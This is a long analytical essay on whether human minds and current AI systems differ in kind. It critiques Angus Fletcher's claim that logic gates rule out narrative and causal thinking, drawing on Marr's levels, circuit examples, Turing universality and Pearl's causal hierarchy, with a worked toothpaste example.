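# Do the human mind and current AI systems differ in kind? Emotion, narrative and adaptive strategy

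## What would it mean for human minds and AI systems to differ in kind?

Scholars disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could ever do everything a human mind does. Some argue that people have capacities AI will always lack, and Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, takes the strongest form of this view. In *From the Page*, an excerpt from his book *Primal Intelligence*, Fletcher (2025) claims that intuition, imagination, emotion and common sense all come from thinking in stories, and that nobody will ever engineer this ability from electronic transistors.

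The other side holds that AI systems already have part of what people have, or can acquire it. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 363 articles and concluded that human and artificial cognition seem to work by comparable mechanisms, relying on statistics, association and approximation rather than perfect logic. It grants that the two differ in embodiment, intentionality and felt experience. It is a narrative review that set out to support the case for likeness, so it uses the articles to build an argument and does not tally results for and against.

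### Kind and degree

The terms of this dispute come from an older one about people and other animals. In *Intellect* (Adler, 2020, a reprint of a much older text), the philosopher Mortimer Adler says that two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has even a single property that the other lacks altogether, such as the backbone that separates vertebrates from invertebrates.

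Adler saw that some differences in kind rest on differences in degree. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, yet all three consist of the same molecules, moving more or less freely. He called such a difference superficial, and reserved "radical" for a difference in kind that no underlying difference in degree explains. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a RAND Corporation paper on Adler's theory, restates the superficial case as a threshold: *x* has a quality that *y* lacks because *x* has at least a certain amount of some other property that varies by degree, and *y* has less. The difference disappears if *y* reaches that amount.

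The threshold suggests a workable definition for AI. Human minds and AI systems differ in kind if some difference between them would remain however much engineers increased the scale, data or training of the same type of system. If such increases close a gap, it was a difference in degree, however abrupt the change looked.

Economos also found a weakness in the idea. Differences in kind are too easy to find. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and on a strict reading every individual thing differs radically from every other, if only because it occupies its own place. Anyone claiming a difference in kind therefore has to say which properties matter. Brains contain living cells and computer chips do not, but that alone proves nothing about thought.

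### Four levels of difference

Much of the confusion clears up once we specify the level at which two systems are supposed to differ. Birds and aeroplanes are a convenient example.

| Level | Bird and aeroplane | Person and AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Material: what the system consists of | Feathers, bone and muscle; metal, plastics and fuel | Neurons; transistors |
| Procedure: how it does the work | Flapping wings supply both lift and thrust; fixed wings supply lift and engines supply thrust | Partly known, and in dispute |
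| Function: what it can do | Both fly, though only the bird can land on a twig | Many shared tasks; the limits are in dispute |
| Experience: whether it feels anything | A bird probably does; hardly anyone thinks an aeroplane does | A person does; for AI the matter is in dispute |

Birds and aeroplanes differ in material, in procedure and probably in experience, but they share the function of flight. Only a theory of lift shows what they have in common. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) observed that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, as a warning to brain scientists who studied only neurons.

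David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had earlier separated such levels for anything that processes information. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he called them "only loosely related". His example was the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer does it step by step with an algorithm, while a laser and photographic plates do it all at once with light. Both the material and the procedure differ, but the answer is the same. Different materials can also carry out the same procedure. The University of Edinburgh's page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives the example of a cash register, whose wires and transistors add up a bill by carrying digits, much as a shopkeeper does with a pencil.

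*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, describes the dependence between levels as supervenience, the philosophers' term for cases where fixing one set of properties fixes another. Two systems that match in every physical detail and face the same surroundings will therefore match in procedure and function too. The dependence runs in only one direction, because many different physical arrangements can realise the same function. Two systems that differ physically may or may not differ in what they can do, so anyone who starts from the contrast between neurons and transistors still has to show that it leads to a difference in function.

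Experience does not fit neatly into Marr's levels of analysis. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) call a system conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is "something it is like" to be that system, as there is for a person who scrapes a knee. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, while their critics hold that experience also depends on some further fact about the body or the material.

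People who say that humans and AI differ in kind are making claims at different levels. Fletcher argues from what minds and machines are made of to what they can do, which commits him to saying that AI will be unable to do some things. He says explicitly that the root of the difference is not consciousness. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also calls the difference one of kind. It argues that human intelligence grows out of a body, a social life and shared norms, while a language model takes no part in the practices that give words their meaning. Yet it allows that AI systems may perform impressively across linguistic tasks. A third candidate is the procedural difference described in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), that the brain keeps reading and writing partly separate while a language model merges them in one statistical code. Any of these claims could be true while the other two are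 false.

### What the machines are

Tremblay and colleagues distinguish symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules, from a second tradition in which the system finds patterns in data. The second tradition produces learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or from trial and error.

Most learned systems of current interest are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, multiply their inputs by weights, add the products and pass a result to further units. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from a target, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the training data and the arrangement of the units, but nobody writes the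 rules that the finished network follows.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) sets out a working model in which the network receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The first stage of training penalises the network by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty, which makes the network give real text a higher probability. To generate text, a program picks a token using the network's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

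Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that receive more reward. The reward may reflect which of two answers people preferred or, in a game, whether the system won. Because reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not examples of the right answer, it can lead a system to moves that nobody showed it. Lin points out that such training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is a mistake to picture it as a filter on top. The weights stay fixed after training. Whatever the model picks up during a conversation stays in its context, the text it is currently processing, unless the product also saves notes elsewhere.

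An AI agent is a program that lets a model act. The program treats some of the model's outputs as commands, such as a search, a database query or a move in an environment. It carries them out and feeds the results back as input for the model's next output. Lin notes that each pass is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole can work as a controller that makes decisions. He distinguishes this from agency in the fuller sense of having beliefs and desires, which competence at a task does not establish.

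The phrase "just predicting the next token" therefore tells us less about a model than it seems to. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, an essay that otherwise stresses the differences, compares two of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 produced fluent but chaotic English, while GPT-5 is a competent coding assistant. Both predict tokens, so prediction cannot explain why only GPT-5 can write working programs. In Adler's terms, the contrast looks like a superficial difference in kind, produced by more scale and more training. The essay also lists differences between language models and people that look more durable: the models did not evolve, usually have no body, run in separate episodes, can run as many copies at once, and learned language before anything else. It adds that none of these facts alone shows that a model has or lacks a given human trait.

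### Emotion, story and strategy

The capacities at issue are affect, narrative thinking and adaptive strategy. Affect covers states, such as fear, anger or relief, that mark a situation as good or bad for an individual and prepare that individual to act. Narrative thinking, which Fletcher also calls storythinking, is reasoning about what happened or could happen as chains of actions, causes and effects. It need not involve fiction; a mechanic working out how a part came to fail is doing it. Adaptive strategy means making and revising plans when the situation, the rules or the opponent differ from past experience.

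Critics of AI treat emotion, narrative and adaptive strategy as one package. Suppose that a guide leading a party towards a mountain pass finds the path buried by a landslide and feels afraid. *Emotion*, an issue of Fletcher's newsletter Operation: Human, quotes his book as saying that such fear carries a specific message, "You have no plan". She then uses narrative to make a new plan. "Plans are plots are stories," Fletcher told Ohio State Alumni Magazine in *Ohio State’s Angus Fletcher*. A plan is a sequence of future actions, each meant to bring about the next state of affairs. The guide imagines going round by the ridge or down to the river, and follows each course to its likely end. She shows courage when she then sets off for the ridge, still afraid and with no guarantee that it is passable.

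Fletcher's essay *Primal Intelligence* (2025), which shares its title with the book, divides the work a little more finely. In this account, intuition detects an exception to the rules, which starts a plan. Imagination generates more possible plans, and common sense selects one that is as new as the situation. Emotion keeps the plan going by signalling when it runs into difficulty.

This is a plausible description of how people cope, and parts of it can be tested by experiment. But it does not yet show that machines can't do the same. Each link pairs a job, such as noticing that a plan has failed, with the means people use to do it, such as fear. An AI system might do the job by other means, as an aeroplane gets its thrust from an engine instead of flapping wings. Fletcher denies this for common sense, which he says requires the same nonlogical operations that drive anxiety in the brain.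 The dispute is largely about whether the human means are the only ones that work.

### Three strengths of claim

"AI lacks X" can mean that current systems lack X, that systems of this type cannot have X, or that no machine can have it. Writers often shift from one meaning to another. In a 2021 article for Nautilus, Fletcher moved within two sentences from the claim that computers cannot read or write literature to the claim that they "never, never will". In the alumni magazine he extended this claim to systems that combine neural networks with written rules, systems with internal models of the world, and quantum computers, arguing that logic gates (the circuit elements that compute operations such as AND, OR and NOT) limit them all. His claim therefore covers far more than language models, but not every possible machine, because he describes the missing ingredient as a physical operation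 in animal neurons, and nothing he says rules out a device built from other parts that performs it.

Tests of current systems bear only on the weakest claim, and even there they need careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what shows on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording, and a model may fail because of the format of the prompt. Researchers sometimes give human volunteers instructions and practice trials but give the model neither. A single success is also weak evidence, since the same puzzle may have been in the model's training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to inferring from failure on particular tasks that a model lacks a whole faculty. It cites researchers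 who concluded from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that "reasoning" models do not think, which follows only if thinking is all or nothing. A pattern of results across many versions of a task does count as evidence, provided people and models are tested on equal terms. Even then, the conclusion covers only the models tested, so it soon becomes outdated.

For a claim about a type of system, the trend across models matters more than any single score. A weakness that shrinks steadily as models grow and train for longer is evidence against a difference in kind. One that persists through several generations of much larger models is evidence for it, though the next generation could still overturn that conclusion. An explanation of why the design must fail would be stronger evidence than either trend. Campero and colleagues show how widely such an argument applies. Researchers such as Gary Marcus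 and Yann LeCun have argued that current algorithms miss something crucial for general intelligence or understanding. This could mean that every digital approach will hit similar limits, or it could show how to build a better one. The answer also depends on what counts as the same type. When engineers add memory, tools and reinforcement learning to a text predictor, a defender of AI will see an improvement to the old type, while a critic may see a new type and take the change as an admission that the old one was inadequate.

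The claim that no machine can have X needs an argument from principle, since no number of failed machines could establish it. The argument must identify something X requires and show that no machine could possess it. A single machine that did X would refute the claim, at least where X is something a system does. Adler accepted this about his own view that conceptual thought is immaterial. Economos reports that he agreed a machine able to converse as plausibly as a person would oblige him to look for the error in his reasoning, and that machines' failure to do so would not prove him right. Where X is a feeling, conversation would not settle the matter in the same way, because a critic can grant that the machine converses like a person and still deny that it feels anything.

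## Does computer hardware rule out thinking in stories?

Fletcher does offer an argument from principle, based on computer hardware. He made it in 2021 in the Nautilus article *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, and again in *Narrative Creativity* (2025), written with Mike Benveniste, a colleague at Ohio State. Fletcher and Benveniste conclude that better data, new software and quantum processors will make no difference. If they are right, people and computers differ in kind, because scale and training don't change how logic gates work. The two versions together make the following argument.

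1. A digital computer does all its processing with logic gates, which compute AND, OR and NOT.
2. Whatever gates compute has the form of an equation, A = Z.
3. An equation is timeless and reversible. It holds in a permanent present, and A = Z means the same as Z = A.
4. A cause comes before its effect, and the two cannot change places.
5. A computer can therefore register that A and Z go together, which is correlation, but not that A brings about Z, which is causation.
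6. Stories, plans and strategies are chains of causes and effects, so no computer can think in them.

As an example, Fletcher and Benveniste say a computer has to turn "fire causes smoke" into "fire = smoke". Equations can be reversed, so the computer cannot rule out that smoke causes fire. The Nautilus article uses a shopper called Bob, who buys a certain toothpaste and then a toothbrush. He bought the toothbrush because he wanted clean teeth, not because he had bought the toothpaste, and Fletcher says a computer cannot distinguish these two explanations.

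The other half of the argument concerns neurons. A neuron receives signals at its dendrites and passes them on at its synapses, in that direction only. If neuron A connects to neuron Z, signals travel from A to Z, and Fletcher takes this to be the brain thinking "A causes Z". Fletcher and Benveniste add an evolutionary history in which only part of the brain is a computer. The first neurons, which appeared more than 525 million years ago, served vision and action. Vision neurons signalled whether food was present, and developed into circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT. Action neurons started, ordered and recorded movements, and developed into brain regions that imagine what could happen.

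In Fletcher's later work, the same difference underlies the four faculties used to carry out a plan: intuition, imagination, common sense and emotion. In his essay *Primal Intelligence*, he says that logicians mistake intuition for pattern-matching, organisational psychologists mistake imagination for the generation of ideas, and computer scientists mistake common sense for a form of inference. He thinks emotion evolved to tell us how we ourselves are doing, not how other people feel. He identified the four faculties during three years of work with US Army Special Operations, and calls them "mechanically impossible" for computer AI.

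The definitions themselves don't rule out a machine. Fletcher defines intuition as spotting exceptions to rules. A language model's training penalty is large when a text departs from what the network predicted, so logic gates can register that an expectation has failed. Responding sensibly to that failure is harder, but only the argument about gates and neurons supports calling it impossible.

### How the claim changed

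In 2021 Fletcher predicted that computers would produce only "word soups", without coherent plots or believable characters, and would never write a short story, however much fiction people fed into them. He wrote that brains can run narrative because of the structure of the neuron, not because of free will, emotion, soul, consciousness or imagination. In the Nautilus interview *Literature Should Be Taught Like Science*, he called his argument "completely mechanical" and said that narrative does not even require imagination.

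Fletcher had published the scholarly version, "Why Computers Will Never Read (or Write) Literature", in the journal *Narrative* a month before the Nautilus article. Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins, who run a digital humanities laboratory at Kenyon College and had published on language models, replied in January 2022 with a ten-page rebuttal, "What the Rise of AI Means for Narrative Studies" (Chun and Elkins 2022). Fletcher answered in the same issue with a 24-page article, "Why Computer AI Will Never Do What We Imagine It Can", whose title covers far more than literature.

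The exchange exasperated William Benzon. In 1976 he and David Hays had proposed, as a thought experiment, a computer system that could read a Shakespeare play, and Benzon had expected to see one within about twenty years. In *Can computers do narrative?*, Benzon (2022) sided with neither party. He wrote that nobody is close to understanding narrative in terms of neurons or computation, so arguing over the boundary is unproductive. Soon afterwards, he nevertheless criticised Fletcher's first article in detail.

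By 2025, Fletcher and Benveniste accepted that language models could produce more than word soups. They agreed that the models could craft new stories, explain why things happen in a story and rewrite it to include new events. But they denied that this was real narrative creativity, and attributed it to story structures that engineers had coded by hand. Their test now depends on how a computer produces a story rather than on the story itself, so a good story from a machine no longer counts against the theory.

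Fletcher's list of things that computers lack has grown. After his book came out, he told Ohio State Alumni Magazine that logic gates cannot replicate narrative processes "like imagination, commonsense and emotion". In 2021 emotion and imagination had been irrelevant to his argument. The two positions are compatible if neurons make narrative possible and narrative makes emotion and imagination possible. But then the claim that machines cannot have emotion depends on the reasoning about gates and adds no independent support for it.

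Fletcher's claim applies only to computers. In the Nautilus article, he agreed that a different kind of AI might run narrative, using some "post-computer technology" free of the limits of electronics. In the summary of a talk on storythinking, he says that such hardware does not yet exist and humans would have to invent it. His argument therefore depends on what logic gates can and cannot do.

### Gates and time

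The first part of the argument is sound. Digital processors consist of logic gates, and NOR gates alone are enough to build all the others. Fletcher and Benveniste mention that the Apollo Guidance Computer, which helped to land astronauts on the Moon, used only NOR gates.

The first problem is that an equation leaves out the direction in which a logic gate works. A NOR gate has two inputs, and its output is 1 only when both are 0. We can describe it with the equation *out* = NOT (*a* OR *b*), but the gate itself turns inputs into an output and can't be run backwards. Three different pairs of inputs (0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1) all give an output of 0, so you can't tell from an output of 0 which pair went in. Similarly, in many programming languages *x* = *x* + 1 is an instruction to add 1 to the number stored as *x* and store the result, even though it is false for every number when read as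 an equation.

Logic also has plenty of one-way statements. For example, "all dogs are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are dogs. In the passage that Fletcher quotes in Nautilus to show how confusing syllogisms are, Aristotle concludes from "all β is α" only that *some* α is β. If-then statements cannot be reversed either. Fletcher says they are the closest that computers get to causation, and he is right that "if A, then Z" does not mean that A causes Z. But these one-way statements contradict his premise that whatever computers compute can be reversed, which was his reason for saying that they fail.

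The idea that equations are stuck in the present confuses when a statement holds with what it is about. The rule for a falling stone, *d* = ½*gt*², holds at all times, and it gives the distance the stone has fallen after any number of seconds. A circuit with memory follows a rule of the same sort:

*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*))

Here *s*(*t*) is what the circuit has stored at step *t*, *x*(*t*) is the external input at that step, and *f* is any function that gates can compute. The rule is fixed, but the stored value changes from step to step, and each new value depends on what happened earlier.

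One bit of memory is enough to show this. Take a burglar alarm that stores *s* = 1 while it is ringing and *s* = 0 while it is silent. Let *w* be 1 when somebody opens the window, and *k* be 1 when somebody turns the reset key. The two together are the outside input *x*, and the rule is:

*s*(*t*+1) = (*s*(*t*) OR *w*(*t*)) AND NOT *k*(*t*)

An alarm is silent at first. Opening the window sets it off, and it keeps ringing until somebody turns the key. Somebody could open the window and turn the key in either order.

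| Order of events | *s* at the start | *s* after one event | *s* after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window, then key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Key, then window | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The alarm ends up silent in one case and ringing in the other. A device confined to a timeless present could not respond differently to these two histories. The alarm needs no special parts, since two NOR gates can store a bit if each sends its output back to the other as an input. This makes the Apollo computer an awkward example for Fletcher and Benveniste. It used the spacecraft's past positions to calculate where it would be next and when to fire the engines.

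Fletcher foresaw such an objection. He replied in Nautilus that a computer exists in time and its electrons obey cause and effect, but the AND-OR-NOT procedures it runs are timeless, so it exists in four dimensions but "can only think in three". The alarm is a counterexample to this too, because the order of events matters in its procedure as well as in its wiring.

A sequence of changes does not by itself establish causation, but the alarm's rule also lets us work out what would have happened if the window had stayed shut. If we set *w* to 0 and run the steps again, the alarm never rings. Fletcher and Benveniste accept that computers can do calculations like this and can test causal models that people have supplied, but they say computers cannot invent such models. Fletcher made a stronger claim in 2021, that a computer's arithmetic unit could never run the causal calculus developed by the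 computer scientist Judea Pearl. If gates could not represent causation at all, a computer could not run even a causal model that somebody else had written. The remaining objection is about where the model comes from, and the design of a gate does not determine whether a computer could invent one.

Gates can also represent plans, such as a new route for the guide whose path lies under a landslide. A planning program lists each possible action with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. For example, crossing the ridge requires the party to be at the camp and the ridge to be clear, and it puts the party at the pass. The program links actions until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. When the landslide makes "the path is open" false, the program searches again and may return the route over the ridge. Programs have worked like this since about 1970. They show that gates can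 represent a chain of causes and effects, but not that a machine could have thought of the ridge by itself, because people wrote the list of actions.

Fletcher and Benveniste also say that Bertrand Russell formally proved the limit. But in their note on his 1912 paper, they write that Russell declared that causation did not exist, because logic could not prove it. That is a claim about the world, made decades before electronic computers. If it were true, there would be no causes for either brains or computers to think about.

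### One-way neurons

The positive half of the argument is no stronger. As Benzon pointed out, signals in an arithmetic circuit also travel in one direction, from inputs to output. If one-way signals are enough for causal thought, then logic gates are capable of it too. If more is required, because what a signal means is separate from how it travels, then the one-way signals of neurons don't show that brains are capable of it. Fletcher's remark about four dimensions relies on that separation for computers, so he would have to accept it for brains as well.

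One event can come before another without causing it, as day always comes before night. If one neuron fires before another, the first firing might have caused the second, the order might be a coincidence, or both might be effects of something else, like Bob's toothpaste and toothbrush. Causes may not always come first, either. In Kant's example, a ball resting on a cushion causes a hollow that lasts as long as the ball stays there.

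Benzon suspected a deeper mistake, because Fletcher seems to assume that a brain can represent a causal process only by copying its form, with an earlier neuron standing for the earlier event. Most representations don't copy the form of what they represent. A printed railway timetable represents moving trains without moving itself, and the sentence "the alarm rang because someone opened the window" puts the effect first. Benzon used the nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built", which links a farmer sowing corn to the malt in the house through a cock, a priest and a cow, and asked whether Fletcher really meant that eleven neurons in a row store this sequence. Benzon thinks it more likely that whole populations of neurons encode even a simple event. A hostile review of Fletcher's latest book, *Primal Intelligence, Artificial Intelligence*, similarly objects that networks, rather than single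 neurons, anticipate action.

In its account of evolution, *Narrative Creativity* describes the visual cortex as a computer, with vision neurons forming circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT. But vision neurons, like action neurons, pass signals in one direction, so one-way firing cannot separate narrative from logic. The book names no other physical feature of action neurons that would.

In the alumni magazine, Fletcher suggests another possible difference, which is that a neuron can initiate an action without any input, whereas a transistor only processes what it receives. That may be true of a single transistor, but three NOT gates connected in a ring will flip their outputs between 0 and 1 for as long as the power is on, with no input signal. Engineers can easily build a circuit that starts by itself. Getting it to start something useful is hard, and the ability to fire without input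 doesn't explain how brains do that.

### What a universal computer can do

Fletcher told the alumni magazine that once you know how a lawnmower works, you know it will never make toast. The comparison would suit a machine with one fixed function, but changing a computer's program changes what it does. The theory behind this is directly relevant to his claim that the limit applies to "any general computing device, aka Turing machine".

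Alan Turing described this imaginary machine in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Every step depends on the one before, so the Turing machine is a very poor example of a device without past or future. Turing then showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other by reading that machine's table of rules from its own tape and carrying them out. An ordinary computer can do the same, up to the limits of its memory. A quantum computer may solve some problems much faster, but an ordinary computer could in principle solve every problem it can, so Fletcher and Benveniste are right to treat the two together.

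Universality is also a reason to reject their remark that a mathematical model can take in new numbers but not new causes. A computer stores rules as strings of numbers, so a program can write a new rule, store it and run it, although the rule may not be a good one.

We also can't infer much about a whole from the properties of its parts. The New Atlantis explains that a computer sorts a list in very simple steps, such as checking whether one number is greater than another. No single comparison sorts the list. Similarly, showing that one gate cannot tell a story does not show that a billion gates cannot, and nobody supposes that a single neuron could tell one.

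If a step-by-step procedure captures what a brain does when it makes a plan, closely enough to produce equally good plans, then a computer with enough memory and time can make such plans too. This follows from Turing's result, but it doesn't prove that a computer can do whatever a brain does. AI's founding papers suggested that neurons perform logical operations, as the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) recalls, but real neurons are more complicated. We need biology rather than mathematics to find out whether everything in a living brain follows a procedure, even approximately. Turing's result also doesn't show that anyone will find the right program, or that it would finish within a lifetime.

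If a simulated planner works out a route over a ridge, real people can walk it. People sometimes object that a simulated storm gets nobody wet, but this doesn't support Fletcher's argument about planning, though it is a serious point about feeling.

To restore the proof, Fletcher would have to find something that neurons do and no procedure can approximate, and then show that narrative depends on it. One-way signalling does not qualify, since a programmer can simulate it in a few lines. Fletcher also accepts that software can make up for another difference in hardware. He says in Nautilus that neurons send graded signals while transistors are either on or off, which once seemed to limit AI to thinking in black and white, but that this no longer matters because fuzzy sets, Bayesian statistics and other techniques let computers mimic the shades of grey. He gives no reason why software could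 not also make up for the direction of a signal.

### Are the story structures hand-coded?

Once language models were writing stories, the theory had to explain how they could. Fletcher and Benveniste argue that engineers "heavily" hand-code these models. They describe a hybrid of machine learning and traditional programming, with predetermined story structures that let a model retell conventional plots in fresh language.

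Early story generators used plot rules or characters' goals that programmers had written out, but language models don't. Their engineers do write some things by hand, including filters that choose training texts and, often, standing instructions for the finished product. But stories go into training as text to be predicted, like recipes and court judgments. Suppose a miller in one story hides a letter in a drawer, and some pages later his daughter opens the drawer. A network will predict the next few words better if its internal state still carries information about the letter. Because training rewards better predictions, it favours keeping track of the letter, without anyone having to write a rule about it.

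Several companies publish the weights of models that write stories, along with the programs that run them, so anyone can inspect them. The programs are fairly short and contain no plots. They consist mostly of multiplication and addition, repeated layer after layer.

Later training on sample answers and ratings influences the stories a model writes. If raters like tidy endings, the model will produce more of them, but this training doesn't give it a set of plot templates to fill in.

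Fletcher and Benveniste could make a milder claim, that language models learn their story structures from human writing and mostly recombine them, and this may well be right. But that claim is about data, not hardware, and human novelists also learn how stories go by reading them. Nor would it support their conclusion that the models cannot discover story structures for themselves. They base that conclusion on the premise that engineers have to program the structures in, which engineers did not do. Training extracted the structures from raw text, which is a modest kind of discovery, even if the models have never added a structure of their own.

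### What is left of the claim

Without the hardware proof, Fletcher can still argue that current language models may fall back on stock plots, plan badly when information is scarce, or fail to think of causes that no text has already named. Fletcher and Benveniste also say that models get worse when they train on their own output. These are empirical claims that don't depend on any view about logic gates. Elkins, who opposed Fletcher in 2022, now argues in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026) that current architectures struggle to generate fiction.

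Claims of this sort don't justify saying "never", and they have to be defended differently. When a system writes a coherent story or revises a failed plan, Fletcher and Benveniste can use their proof to reply that it only appears to do so, because a machine built from logic gates cannot really do either. Without the proof, they would have to identify an error the system makes.

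## Can a learned system tell causes from correlations?

Fletcher says that computers mistake correlation for causation, and in Nautilus he credits Judea Pearl with documenting this error. Pearl's theory does show a limit on what anyone can learn about causes from observation alone. It is also precise enough to work through the example of Bob, the shopper with the toothpaste and the toothbrush, using numbers.

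Using a supplied causal model, discovering one by experiment, and thinking of a cause that nobody has listed are different abilities, and a system might have one without the others.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches with seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns what goes together, such as how likely a shopper who buys toothpaste is to buy a toothbrush as well. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, such as how likely she would be to buy a toothbrush if the shop put a free tube of toothpaste in her basket. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether Bob, who bought both, would have bought the toothbrush if he had not bought the toothpaste.

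We write the associational question as P(brush | paste), the probability of a brush given that we see paste. The interventional question is P(brush | do(paste)), where the do-operator means that somebody sets the value of paste from outside, regardless of what the shopper intended.

All these questions have definite answers once we have a structural causal model. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside it with certain probabilities, and a function for each of the variables it explains. For the shop, the functions are:

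want ← *f*₁(*U*₁)
paste ← *f*₂(want, *U*₂)
brush ← *f*₃(want, *U*₃)

The *U*s stand for everything else about the shopper, such as how much money she has with her. We get the causal graph by drawing an arrow to each variable from the variables its function uses. In this graph, arrows run from wanting clean teeth to paste and to brush.

To work out the effect of an intervention, we replace the function for paste with a constant and leave the other functions alone. For a counterfactual, we first use what actually happened to narrow down the background values, then change the function for paste and run the model again with those same values.

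Observation and intervention can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug in which 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If doctors gave it to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everybody else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have, so the survival figures make it look effective. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

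### Bob's toothpaste

Suppose that half of all shoppers want clean teeth. Of these, 80% buy paste and 60% buy a brush, and neither purchase affects the other. Of the rest, 20% buy paste and 10% buy a brush. For 1,000 shoppers we get:

| | Buy paste | Paste buyers who buy a brush | Don't buy paste | Others who buy a brush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want clean teeth (500) | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| Don't care (500) | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
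| All shoppers (1,000) | 500 | 250 | 500 | 100 |

Paste has no effect on brush sales, even though P(brush | paste) is 0.50 and P(brush | no paste) is 0.20. If the shop gives everybody free paste, 300 of the shoppers who want clean teeth will buy a brush and so will 50 of the others, for a total of 350 out of 1,000. If the shop takes paste off the shelves, it will also sell 350 brushes. P(brush | do(paste)) and P(brush | do(no paste)) are therefore both 0.35.

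A few lines of Python do the same calculation:

```
want  = {True: 0.5, False: 0.5}
paste = {True: 0.8, False: 0.2}
brush = {True: 0.6, False: 0.1}

seen = (sum(want[w] * paste[w] * brush[w] for w in want)
        / sum(want[w] * paste[w] for w in want))
done = sum(want[w] * brush[w] for w in want)
```

The program gets 0.50 for `seen` and 0.35 for `done`. The line for `done` leaves out the probability of buying paste, because in an intervention the shopper's wishes no longer determine whether she has any. The model also implies that Bob would have bought his brush anyway, because that purchase depends on what he wants and not on his paste. Fletcher says a computer's transistors cannot make this distinction, but the program makes it on an ordinary laptop.

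The programmer, though, did the hard part by deciding that wanting clean teeth leads to both purchases and that neither purchase leads to the other. The program could not check whether she was right.

### Where the graph comes from

Suppose the shop has only its till receipts, which record paste and brushes but not motives. A rival model would produce exactly the same receipts. In this model, half of shoppers buy paste on a whim, and having paste makes people think of brushes, so half of those with paste buy a brush, while only a fifth of the other shoppers do. But if this model is right, free paste would sell 500 brushes instead of 350, and the shop couldn't work out which figure to expect even with a billion more receipts.

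Recording the motive doesn't establish the cause either. The table could be the same if buying paste made people want clean teeth, and wanting clean teeth made them buy brushes. In that case, giving paste away would again sell 500 brushes.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is generally true. For every structural causal model, there is another that gives all the same observations but different answers about interventions. Experiments have a similar limit, because they almost never determine all the counterfactuals. ("Almost never" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.) Suppose the shop ran a proper experiment and found that 50% of people given paste buy a brush and 20% of people denied it do. These results are consistent with different answers about whether someone who got paste and bought a brush would have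 bought one without it. If everybody in the 20% would also have bought one with paste, the probability is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. If paste puts off exactly those people and attracts others, the probability is zero.

This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, is about data and assumptions rather than hardware, so it applies to brains as well as computers. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that more computing time, memory or data of the same sort cannot get around it. A shopkeeper who had only the receipts would be as stuck as the computer. She usually does better because she can give away some toothpaste and see what happens, and because she already knows a good deal about why people buy toothbrushes.

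The theorem does not make causal inference impossible either. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the field as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations. Given such assumptions, even passive data can reveal part of a causal graph. Suppose some shoppers find a toothpaste coupon in the newspaper and buy more toothpaste, but do not want clean teeth any more than other people do. If buying toothpaste made people want clean teeth, the coupon would have increased that desire too. So we can rule out an arrow from buying toothpaste to wanting clean teeth, provided that no other influence happens to cancel the effect exactly. Programs have long used this kind of reasoning to search for causal graphs.

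### What Pearl and Russell wrote

Pearl (2018) says in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that learning systems working in a purely statistical, "model-free" way can't reason about interventions or look back on what might have been. He lists seven tasks that are beyond such systems but that the tools of causal modelling have already accomplished. Fletcher refers in Nautilus to "Judea Pearl's proof that the computer ALU cannot perform causal reasoning", but Pearl's objection is to model-free learning, not to the ALU, which is the arithmetic unit built from logic gates.

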